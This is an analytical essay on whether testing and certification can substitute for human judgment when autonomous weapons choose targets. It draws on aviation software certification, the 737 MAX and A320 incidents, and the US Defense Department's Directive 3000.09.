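# Testing and certification as a substitute for human judgment when an autonomous weapon attacks

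## The claim that a tested weapon can be trusted to choose its targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s. After its crew launches it, the Harpy searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys the ones it finds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* classes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support.

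Much of the dispute is about who, if anyone, looks at the target before the weapon strikes. A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that nobody needs to, provided that engineers and testers did their work properly beforehand. The defender can point to aviation, where certified flight-control software moves an airliner's control surfaces without a pilot approving each movement. If thorough checking can justify that kind of trust in an aircraft, perhaps it can also justify trusting a weapon to choose its own targets.

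The definition above is close to the US military's, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find similar definitions at the International Committee of the Red Cross, at Human Rights Watch and among scholars critical of the weapons. They object that it is too broad because it covers landmines, missile interceptors and, on a literal reading, human soldiers, who also select and attack targets without further input. Their own base definition covers only "machine-based" systems, and it includes any weapon that would select targets when working properly, so a malfunction does not exempt a weapon from the rules. They add that a weapon that keeps learning in the field, and may alter its own program there, almost certainly cannot go through the testing it would need before anyone could permissibly field it. The case for trusting a tested weapon is therefore strongest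 when its software does not change after testing.

### A munition that hunts radar vehicles

This invented example, including its numbers, illustrates the remaining terms. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. Suppose a commander sends one to search 100 square kilometres for vehicles carrying an enemy's air-defence radars. In tests, the munition accepted 95% of real radar vehicles as targets. It also wrongly accepted 1 in every 1,000 civilian trucks. This is its false-acceptance rate, the share of objects other than lawful targets that it accepts as targets.

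The 95% is the chance that the munition accepts a radar vehicle when it meets one, not the chance that any given attack will hit a radar vehicle. The share of its attacks that would hit a radar vehicle also depends on how many radar vehicles and how many trucks are in the square, and the test figures include neither number.

The *point of attack* is when and where force reaches a particular target. For the munition, it is the end of the dive, on a stretch of road, perhaps an hour after launch. *Situational judgment* is a person's assessment of whether a particular attack should go ahead, given the circumstances at that moment. An operator exercises it when she sees on the video feed that a bus has pulled up beside the radar vehicle and calls off the dive.

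*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written specification. For example, engineers run the munition's recognition software over thousands of stored images and confirm that it accepts 95% of the radar vehicles, as the specification requires. A weapon can pass this check and still be unsuitable for the war in which it is used. *Validation* means checking that the specification and the system fit their intended use, such as by asking whether the enemy has recently begun to mount its radars on a commercial truck that the specification leaves out.

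*Test and evaluation* means running a system under chosen conditions and judging the results, first for developers and then with military users. The manufacturer's engineers might fly the munition over a desert range with old trucks on it, and an artillery regiment might repeat the exercise a year later. *Certification* is an authority's formal decision that the evidence is good enough for a stated use, as when a defence ministry approves the munition only for daylight use over open country. Certification also involves human judgment, because somebody in an office has to decide, about trucks in general, that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable.

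### Four premises

Set out as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. People can specify correct target selection in advance.
2. Testing can show that the weapon meets that specification with an acceptable error rate.
3. The battlefield will stay within the tested conditions.
4. A lawful and justified attack needs nothing beyond meeting the specification.

If all four premises are true, a person judging the situation at the point of attack would add nothing, and the weapon could attack without one. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which premise is false. The first three are questions of engineering and fact, but the fourth, about lawful and justified attacks, is a question of law and moral philosophy, and no improvement in the weapon's recognition software could establish it.

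The premises also conflict, because whatever makes the fourth easier to believe tends to make the first two harder to believe. Engineers can write down a specification such as "attack radar vehicles" fairly well, and testers can test it, but it leaves out bystanders, and few people would accept that a radar vehicle is a fit target regardless of who is standing next to it. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Adding that rule would bring the specification much closer to covering everything a lawful attack needs. But the advantage of destroying one radar depends on what the commander's aircraft are doing that afternoon, and it is hard to see what a tester on a desert range would measure. A fixed rule such as "no people within 50 metres" can be tested, but it would be wrong in some cases.

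The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable, and that opaque software components leave performance unknown in untested scenarios. Most of the guidebook describes methods for improving the tests and requirements. It also notes that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

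A comparison in Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, shows most clearly how much can depend on the premise about tested conditions. The Phalanx, a gun system that shoots down missiles approaching a warship, fires without waiting for a person to approve each target. An anti-personnel landmine also acts alone, and neither weapon can tell a lawful target from a civilian. Many states have banned the landmine, while the Phalanx has provoked no similar alarm. Corn attributes the difference to the setting, since hardly anything except an attacking missile flies low and fast towards a warship at sea. The landmine lies where anybody may walk. Trust in the Phalanx thus depends mostly on an environment with almost nothing to confuse it, and little on any ability to discriminate. The radar-hunting munition discriminates far better than a landmine does, but it works in a far more cluttered place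 than the open sea.

### Replacing a judgment and supporting one

People who say that testing makes an autonomous weapon trustworthy may be making a strong claim, that testing and certification replace the operator's judgment at the point of attack, or a weak one, that they support a judgment someone still makes. Almost everyone accepts some form of the weak claim, since nobody can use a weapon responsibly without a fair idea of what it will do.

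Horowitz and Scharre (2015) state the weak version most clearly in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They looked at how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons and identified three components of human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The third component, the only one that includes testing, is that the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

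Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying wholly on sensors and computers, and who may be unable to recall the missile. They still count the pilot as in control, because trained operators understand how the weapon behaves and where its limits lie, and can judge whether an engagement is "lawful and appropriate in that instance". They contrast the pilot with a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, firing a weapon without understanding what the action does. Better testing could make the light more accurate, but the person pressing the button would be no better informed.

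The weak version requires less than some campaigners want. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that favours restrictions, had proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult. They leave open whether humans must control each attack or can exercise control at a higher level, through the rules of engagement or the design of the weapon. If good design alone counted as sufficient control, the weak version would become the strong one. US policy is similarly flexible. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules for such weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in deciding how,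 when, where and why to use a weapon, without manual control of it.

The commander who launches the radar-hunting munition has chosen the square and the hour, and she presumably knows something about the traffic, but she has not judged the particular vehicle that the munition will dive on. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank, wherever it has gone. Under the strong version of the claim, approval at launch and a good certificate are enough for whatever the weapon then finds.

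M. L. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, comes closest to defending the claim that a tested weapon can be trusted to choose its targets. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". Senior decision makers would certify in advance that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Testers would certify that the weapon can identify and engage it with a better chance of success than a human.

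She bases her case on people's poor judgment under pressure. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. She argues that if commanders know people in that position are prone to such errors, it could be "more ethical for commanders to launch a certified autonomous weapon".

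That is a serious argument, but Cummings limits it herself. In 2019 she wrote that machine vision was far too unreliable for moving or unexpected targets and that engineers did not know how to test it for such errors, so people had to keep identifying those targets for the time being. Her example of a weapon that already meets the standard is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which is fired at buildings and bridges that people have chosen. Its record supports letting a weapon deliver an attack, but is much weaker evidence for letting it choose the target. Another of her cases shows how choosing a target in advance can go wrong. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because faulty maps and a poor review had put the embassy's coordinates in place of a warehouse's. A weapon that always hit its certified coordinates would also have hit the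 embassy.

Corn reaches a similar position from military law. He observes that soldiers are already autonomous weapon systems of a kind. No commander can be certain how a soldier will behave, but armies send soldiers out anyway because training and responsible command give enough confidence that they will obey the law. He therefore argues that states should field an autonomous weapon only once they can validate that its compliance is comparable to a soldier's, or better. The standard is attractive, but the comparison supports the strong version less than it first appears to, because that version needs testing to make up for the absence of a soldier's judgment at the point of attack. By Corn's own account, armies train soldiers to develop that judgment because no training can reproduce everything that combat will bring.

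### Why militaries want the strong version

The most pressing reason is jamming, because an operator can judge an attack only while the data link works, and enemies try hard to cut it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the expected benefit of these weapons is that they can operate where communications are degraded or denied. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can operate without radio control and reportedly uses AI to select and attack targets. If the link to the radar-hunting munition fails during its search, its owners can either let it continue alone or give up the mission.

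But jamming does not always force that choice. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could continue after losing the signal. The strong version is necessary only when nobody can pick out the target before the link drops. This is the case for the munition, because its purpose is to find vehicles that nobody has located yet.

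Speed is the older reason. Even an attentive person takes about half a second to react to a problem, as Cummings notes in Technology and Society, and an incoming rocket may leave no time for deliberation. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can engage such threats without a person approving each shot, although people set the rules, switch the systems on and supervise them. The argument from speed is strong for a ship under missile attack but much weaker for a munition that may circle for an hour over a parked vehicle.

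Anduril, an American defence company, advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems under a single human operator, though its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator of its Altius drone still made the final call on each target. That arrangement becomes harder to maintain as the teams grow. If one operator had 50 munitions, each reporting a possible target every ten minutes, the operator would have 12 seconds for each decision, with no breaks. The Pentagon wants growth. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026, part of a shift from expensive conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones.

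The officials in charge of that effort do not intend to rely on certificates alone. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote, "These new systems will not be declared ready on paper." Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the military buys in quantity. The officials were writing about purchasing and did not propose removing the operator. Still, evidence from combat is available only after the weapon has been used in combat, and the strong version of the claim requires evidence before the first attack.

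## How flight-control software is certified, and what that proves

Civil aviation is the natural model for anyone who wants to trust a weapon before its first attack, because it gathers its evidence before an aircraft enters service. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator agrees that its design meets the safety rules. The regulators, which do not build or sell aircraft themselves, are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

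### From a list of failures to one in a billion hours

Certification begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers go through the aircraft's functions, such as moving the elevators that pitch its nose up and down. They ask what would happen if each function stopped, acted when it should not, or acted on false data. They grade each failure by its effects, and the grade determines how rare the failure must be. The table gives the grades and rates in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the software level that DO-178C, the industry's software standard, assigns to each grade.

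| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
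| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The billion-hour figure comes from dividing the allowed accident rate among possible failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the general aim is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the target in terms of a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, there is roughly a 10% chance that one of them will suffer a given failure of this kind. They consider this target reasonable because the system is probably one of many on board whose failure could kill people.

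The FAA requires more than a low calculated failure rate. With narrow exceptions, it does not accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is calculated to be, so designers have to provide a second safeguard. It also says that meeting the numerical targets provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

### Tracing, coverage and redundancy

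DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011, sets objectives for the people who write and check software, with 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. It sets no failure rate because software doesn't wear out the way a hydraulic pump does. Engineers can count how often thousands of similar pumps have failed, but a software fault is present from the first day and has no effect until a particular input triggers it.

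Many of these objectives concern tracing. Engineers break each aircraft requirement down into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and finally into code, and they record the links in both directions. They use the links to find required functions that nobody has written. They also find code that no requirement calls for, which they must remove or justify because it may make the aircraft do something nobody asked for.

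Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. In an invented example, the software deploys thrust reversers, which help an aircraft brake after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and either the left or the right lever is back. Level C requires only that every statement in the program runs, and one test that deploys the reversers achieves this. Level B requires that the decision comes out both true and false, which takes two tests. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough if they are chosen well.

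Full coverage at level A is strong evidence that the tests have exercised every part of the logic, but not that the engineers chose the right conditions. If the thrust reversers should also depend on the aircraft's speed but no requirement includes it, the program can still pass all of these checks.

Redundancy is the second safeguard. If two components each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Multiplying the probabilities this way works well for wear and broken wires, but not for two computers running the same program, since both contain the same faults. Separate teams can write separate programs, but people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions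 of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Redundancy also adds complexity. The AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter, had three flight-control channels that ran without a common clock, because its developers feared that lightning or interference might disable synchronised channels all at once. *Design for validation* reports that most of the anomalies in the aircraft's flight tests came from design oversights in integration, many of them involving unexpected interactions between the channels.

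### Why tests alone cannot demonstrate the target

To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, testers need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand computers running side by side would need about 340 years, provided that none of them failed. This calculation assumes that the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, so its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). The test must be long enough that a system with a rate of exactly one in a billion would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Setting e^(−t/1,000,000,000) equal to 0.05 gives t = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20, or about 3 billion hours.

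Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies on test and still 114 years with 10,000, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer with no prior opinion of a program who sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds to another 1,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer could instead start with a high opinion of the program, but then most of the final confidence comes from that opinion. If the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, for example, the observer more or less has to believe that the program meets the target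 before the test starts.

Finding and fixing faults during testing makes software more reliable, but progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. In tests of a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

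In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that faster computers let testers simulate far more running time than before. Their doubts had shifted to whether the simulation could be trusted and to the oracle, the means of deciding whether an answer is right. A flight-control program's output can often be checked against an equation, but the radar-hunting munition's choices would have to be checked against somebody's opinion about whether each vehicle was a lawful target, and more simulated hours would not improve that opinion.

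They also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the claim. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore 2014), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, likewise argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A munition might have to meet a much looser target than one error in a billion hours, which would take less time to test. The arithmetic therefore does not rule out useful tests of weapons, although it does show that passengers' trust in flight-control software cannot have come from testing alone.

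### What aviation relies on instead

The committee that wrote DO-178B, the standard's previous version, tried to find a way to state a numerical failure rate for software but gave up. Littlewood and Strigini quote its 1992 draft, which concluded that no existing method gave figures trustworthy enough for certifying software. The standard requires evidence of careful work instead. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this as requiring a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove that rate, accepting "some other, insufficient method".

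The objection rests on a simple formula. If a way of working has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer started with no opinion of it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After twenty successes in twenty projects, that chance is 21/22, or about 95%. This is a respectable record for a method of building software, but the remaining 5% chance of failure is far greater than one in a billion.

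Designers also make up part of the difference by changing a trusted design a little at a time, keeping dangerous functions simple and separate, and putting independent monitors beside the main computers. Once the aircraft enters service, the fleet accumulates more hours in a few years than any laboratory could. Littlewood and Strigini think that even if a design met the target, nobody would know until after "a very great deal of operational use". Much of today's confidence in established flight-control systems therefore comes from their service record, which a new weapon does not have.

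Pilots are also part of the safety argument. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider which warnings the crew will get, whether the crew can detect the fault, how they must respond, and which mistakes they are likely to make. Some failures count as major rather than catastrophic because the crew can deal with them. A passenger who trusts the software is therefore also trusting two pilots who can see outside. People who make the strong version of the claim about weapons rely on the passenger's confidence but leave out the pilots.

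Littlewood and Strigini report, with evident irritation, that some engineers have cited their argument to defend DO-178B, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, certifying without the demonstration must have been correct. The defence has some force, because regulators have to decide somehow and airliners are very safe. But that safety also depends on pilots, investigators and decades of corrections, so it is poor evidence for what the certificate would achieve on its own.

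### A computer that takes control from the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), now in service on fighters, overrides human judgment at the critical moment. It is the best example defenders of tested weapons could choose. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not steered away, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at about 5 g, without waiting for anyone's approval.

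The engineers required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to avoid collisions, which is its purpose. They therefore made it wait until the final second or two, after any conscious pilot would already have pulled up, so that it would almost never interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose. The pilot can also override it.

Engineers tested early versions of the system on the AFTI F-16 from the 1980s, and American and Swedish teams tested the idea together in the 1990s. In a further programme around 2010, test pilots repeatedly dived a modified F-16 at deserts and mountains. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014.

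In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 rolled over and dived while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive as he was regaining consciousness. By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving at least ten aircraft.

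This is a success for assurance before fielding, and a counterexample to the view that a machine should never act without a human's approval. But the problem suited the method unusually well. "Do not hit the ground" is a complete statement of what the system is for. Mountains stay where they are mapped, and nobody disguises them. If the system fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than without it, and if it acts needlessly, it usually just annoys the pilot. A munition that followed the same three rules would give attacking its target the lowest priority, so it would let many real targets go. Such a munition could be built, but it is not what militaries usually describe when they explain why they want autonomy.

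### Two certified systems that failed

The Boeing 737 MAX went through the whole certification process. Its control system included MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

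Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. They graded this failure as major in normal flight, because they assumed pilots would recognise it and correct the trim within seconds. The rule against single failures applies only to failures graded catastrophic, so MCAS was allowed to rely on a single sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. In the accidents, that fault also shook the control column and set off several other warnings, and the crews did not respond as Boeing's analysis had assumed. A US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic.

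The first step, the hazard analysis, failed. MCAS did what its specification required, so engineers could have traced its code to the requirements and tested all of it without finding anything wrong. Independent oversight might have caught the mistake, but it was weak because the FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing's employees. Feedback was also slow. After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the existing procedure and let the aircraft keep flying. In a 2020 law, Congress called for more emphasis on clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, and the FAA carried out that instruction in its 2024 guidance.

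The Airbus A320 failure was much milder, and its cause is less certain. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports from the American investigators' preliminary findings that the aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air and that 18 passengers and 4 cabin crew had minor injuries.

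Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. Operators of about 6,000 aircraft spent the weekend changing software, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). The directive required operators to replace software version L104 in the elevator and aileron computers with its predecessor, L103+. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the newer version was meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

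Aircraft engineers have known for decades that radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Daniels (2025) says that his team's software for the Airbus A380 landing gear kept three copies of critical data, one of them inverted, so that it could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others. He guesses that the developers of L104 added a function without protecting its data in this way. If so, the failure was in the analysis of the change, which should have led to requirements and tests for this known hazard in the new code.

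That remains a guess. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), Ladkin, another safety specialist, could not tell from the directive whether the weakness was in the hardware or the software. According to the French notice, the event occurred during a probable switchover between two of the control computers. EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), a draft replacement for the emergency directive, calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

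Whatever the cause, the other safeguards worked. The autopilot stayed engaged and recovered the aircraft, investigators had the data, and the regulator could order a fleet-wide correction within a month of one incident with minor injuries. But the case casts some doubt on the belief that small changes to a trusted design keep it trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that some large programs reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

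### Why learned components fit badly

People wrote the code for MCAS and the A320's computers line by line. The recognition software in a munition would almost certainly be a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a training process has adjusted to fit examples. DO-178C is poorly suited to certifying such a program.

In flight-control software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the line of code that checks whether the wheels are on the ground, but no particular number among a neural network's millions implements "accept radar vehicles" or "reject buses". The training images largely serve as the specification, and they contain whatever their collectors happened to include. Structural coverage is also almost meaningless for a network, because the code that runs a typical one is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single photograph can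 exercise nearly all of it. A network that recognises radars and one that recognises nothing can both achieve full coverage on the same test.

A builder can test a bridge at twice the expected load and trust it under any lighter load, but ordinary software lacks the continuity that justifies this inference. A neural network lacks it too, since a small change in an image can change its answer, and it is hard to say which of two images is the more severe test.

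EASA has responded with an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers state the conditions in which the component will work, show that their data represents those conditions, document the training, and provide evidence that the network's performance carries over to new data. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, covers components that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. The paper also requires developers to freeze the model before approval. In November 2025 EASA made a formal proposal based on this work and opened a consultation that ran into February 2026. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE has been drafting a companion process standard, known as ARP6983 and ED-324, since 2019. At the start of 2026, European aviation was still working out how to approve a network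 that advises a pilot. Defenders of autonomous weapons therefore cannot yet cite an established aviation method for certifying a network that acts alone in a safety-critical role.

### Flight control and target selection

The FAA does not require calculated probabilities for certain emergency equipment in passenger cabins, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probability of each scenario. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. In this respect, a street with soldiers, drivers and bystanders is more like an evacuation than like the airflow over a wing.

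Weapons designers do have one advantage over aircraft designers, because a munition can usually be designed not to attack in uncertain cases, whereas an airliner cannot stop in mid-air. The advantage is much smaller for a gun defending a ship, where the crew may die if the gun does not fire.

| | Flight control | Target selection |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiable correct output | Mostly yes: engineers can state how a control surface should move for a given input | In part: "radar vehicle" is fairly easy to describe, but whether to attack it also depends on who is nearby and what the attack would gain |
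| Physics or human behaviour | Mainly physics, though the 737 MAX shows how much can rest on assumptions about pilots | Largely human behaviour, by soldiers and civilians alike |
| Hostile actors | Rare in normal civil operation, and the weather does not adapt to the software | Expected: the enemy hides, builds decoys, jams signals and learns from earlier attacks |
| Safe fallback state | No immediate one in flight, so designers provide backup computers, simpler control modes and a pilot | Often available, by not attacking, but costly when the weapon is defending people |
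| Feedback after errors | Usually good: flight recorders, surviving crews, public investigations and fleet-wide corrections | Often poor: the munition destroys itself, and the attacker may never reach the site or learn who was killed |
| Independent regulator | Yes, though the FAA delegated much of its review of the 737 MAX to Boeing | Usually no: the armed forces or defence ministry that wants the weapon also approves it |

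## What a weapon must pass before it is fielded

The US Department of Defense tests and approves its own autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it, but it is among the most detailed sets of rules that any government has published for these weapons. The radar-hunting munition would have to meet many requirements under it.

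### The route to approval

The first approval comes before most of the testing, when engineers have a preliminary design and the weapon is about to enter formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second most senior military officer) must all agree. They check that the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that its way of choosing targets accounts for risks to everything that is not a target, and that there is a testing plan. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.

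Engineers then verify and validate the hardware and software, partly by attacking them as hackers would, and run developmental tests. The directive requires them to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things a complicated system does that nobody designed it to do, but doesn't explain how to look for it. The tests must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data. For example, if the enemy began mounting radars on commercial trucks, engineers might have to update the munition within days.

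Operational tests come closer to war, and soldiers rather than engineers use the weapon. It has to work in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requires people to play the enemy by hiding radars, building decoys and jamming signals. They have only a few weeks to think of tricks, less time than a real enemy would have over a whole war.

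The services also have boards that review the safety of munitions, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. These boards have traditionally worried about warheads that explode in the launcher or on the deck. The directive refers designers to Military Standard 882E, which works much like the hazard analysis for airliners but also grades software by how much control it has. Software that can cause a mishap before anyone can step in gets the closest scrutiny. On the standard's example scale, the rarest mishaps have a chance of less than one in a million over an item's life. For a munition that flies once, for an hour, this is roughly a thousand times looser than the airliner's one in a billion. A looser target is reasonable for something that carries no passengers, but the people on the road below it have not accepted the risk as a passenger has.

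Before a weapon is fielded, lawyers finish reviewing whether it is lawful, and senior officials review it a second time, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research. The officials must verify that the tests covered realistic conditions and that training gives operators a sound understanding of the weapon's limits. Someone must also monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Under the directive, any operational use is fielding, even of a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling a combat deployment an experiment.

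Later changes to the weapon require more testing to confirm that its critical safety features still work. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved, the weapon also needs a new senior review. People can disagree about which changes are substantial. For example, teaching the munition to recognise radars on commercial trucks changes both its algorithm and its targets, and it could then mistake any commercial truck in the square for a target. A cautious official would consider that substantial and want a new review, but a commander losing aircraft to those radars would probably call it a small update.

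The directive sets no pass mark. It requires testing, training and doctrine together to give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It leaves other documents and other people to decide whether, for example, wrongly accepting 1 truck in 1,000 as a target is acceptable. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the *non-AI* elements of a weapon, while the Pentagon's chief AI officer makes policy on what counts as a testable requirement for the AI. This split may be no more than a division of labour, but it matters because the AI has to tell a radar vehicle from a bus.

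The definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a munition that dives on a decoy has failed even if its software did exactly what the specification required, as MCAS did.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

Four groups of weapons need no senior review, although they still need testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
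- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects;
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The second exemption covers weapons like the Phalanx, for which the argument from speed is strongest. That argument is weaker for the third exemption, because an unmanned boat has no crew to protect. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

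The munition could fall under the first exemption, depending on how it is used. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but selecting a type of target does not count. A munition that searches 100 square kilometres for any radar vehicle is therefore autonomous and needs the review. If a scout has already found one radar, the crew can launch the munition straight at it, timing the launch so that the radar is probably the only target in view when the seeker switches on. The directive classes homing munitions used in this way as semi-autonomous. The airframe, warhead and recognition software could be identical in both cases. If the army intends only the second use, the three officials do not need to review the weapon, but a commander who later wants to use it for a wide search must get approval first.

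That rule makes sense, since the wide search is riskier. But it depends on the commander and her staff remembering, under pressure, that two missions which look alike on the launch screen have different approvals.

### What the directive leaves to commanders

Commanders must use a weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, certification and training, and with "appropriate care" under the law of war. The directive does not require anyone to look at each target before an attack.

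The closest substitute for human judgment is a limit on time and place. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or contact an operator. If the munition drifts out of the permitted area and can't contact an operator because the enemy has jammed its data link, it must break off the attack. The limit reduces the number of unexpected situations the weapon can encounter, but it does not help when a bus pulls up beside a radar within the permitted area and period.

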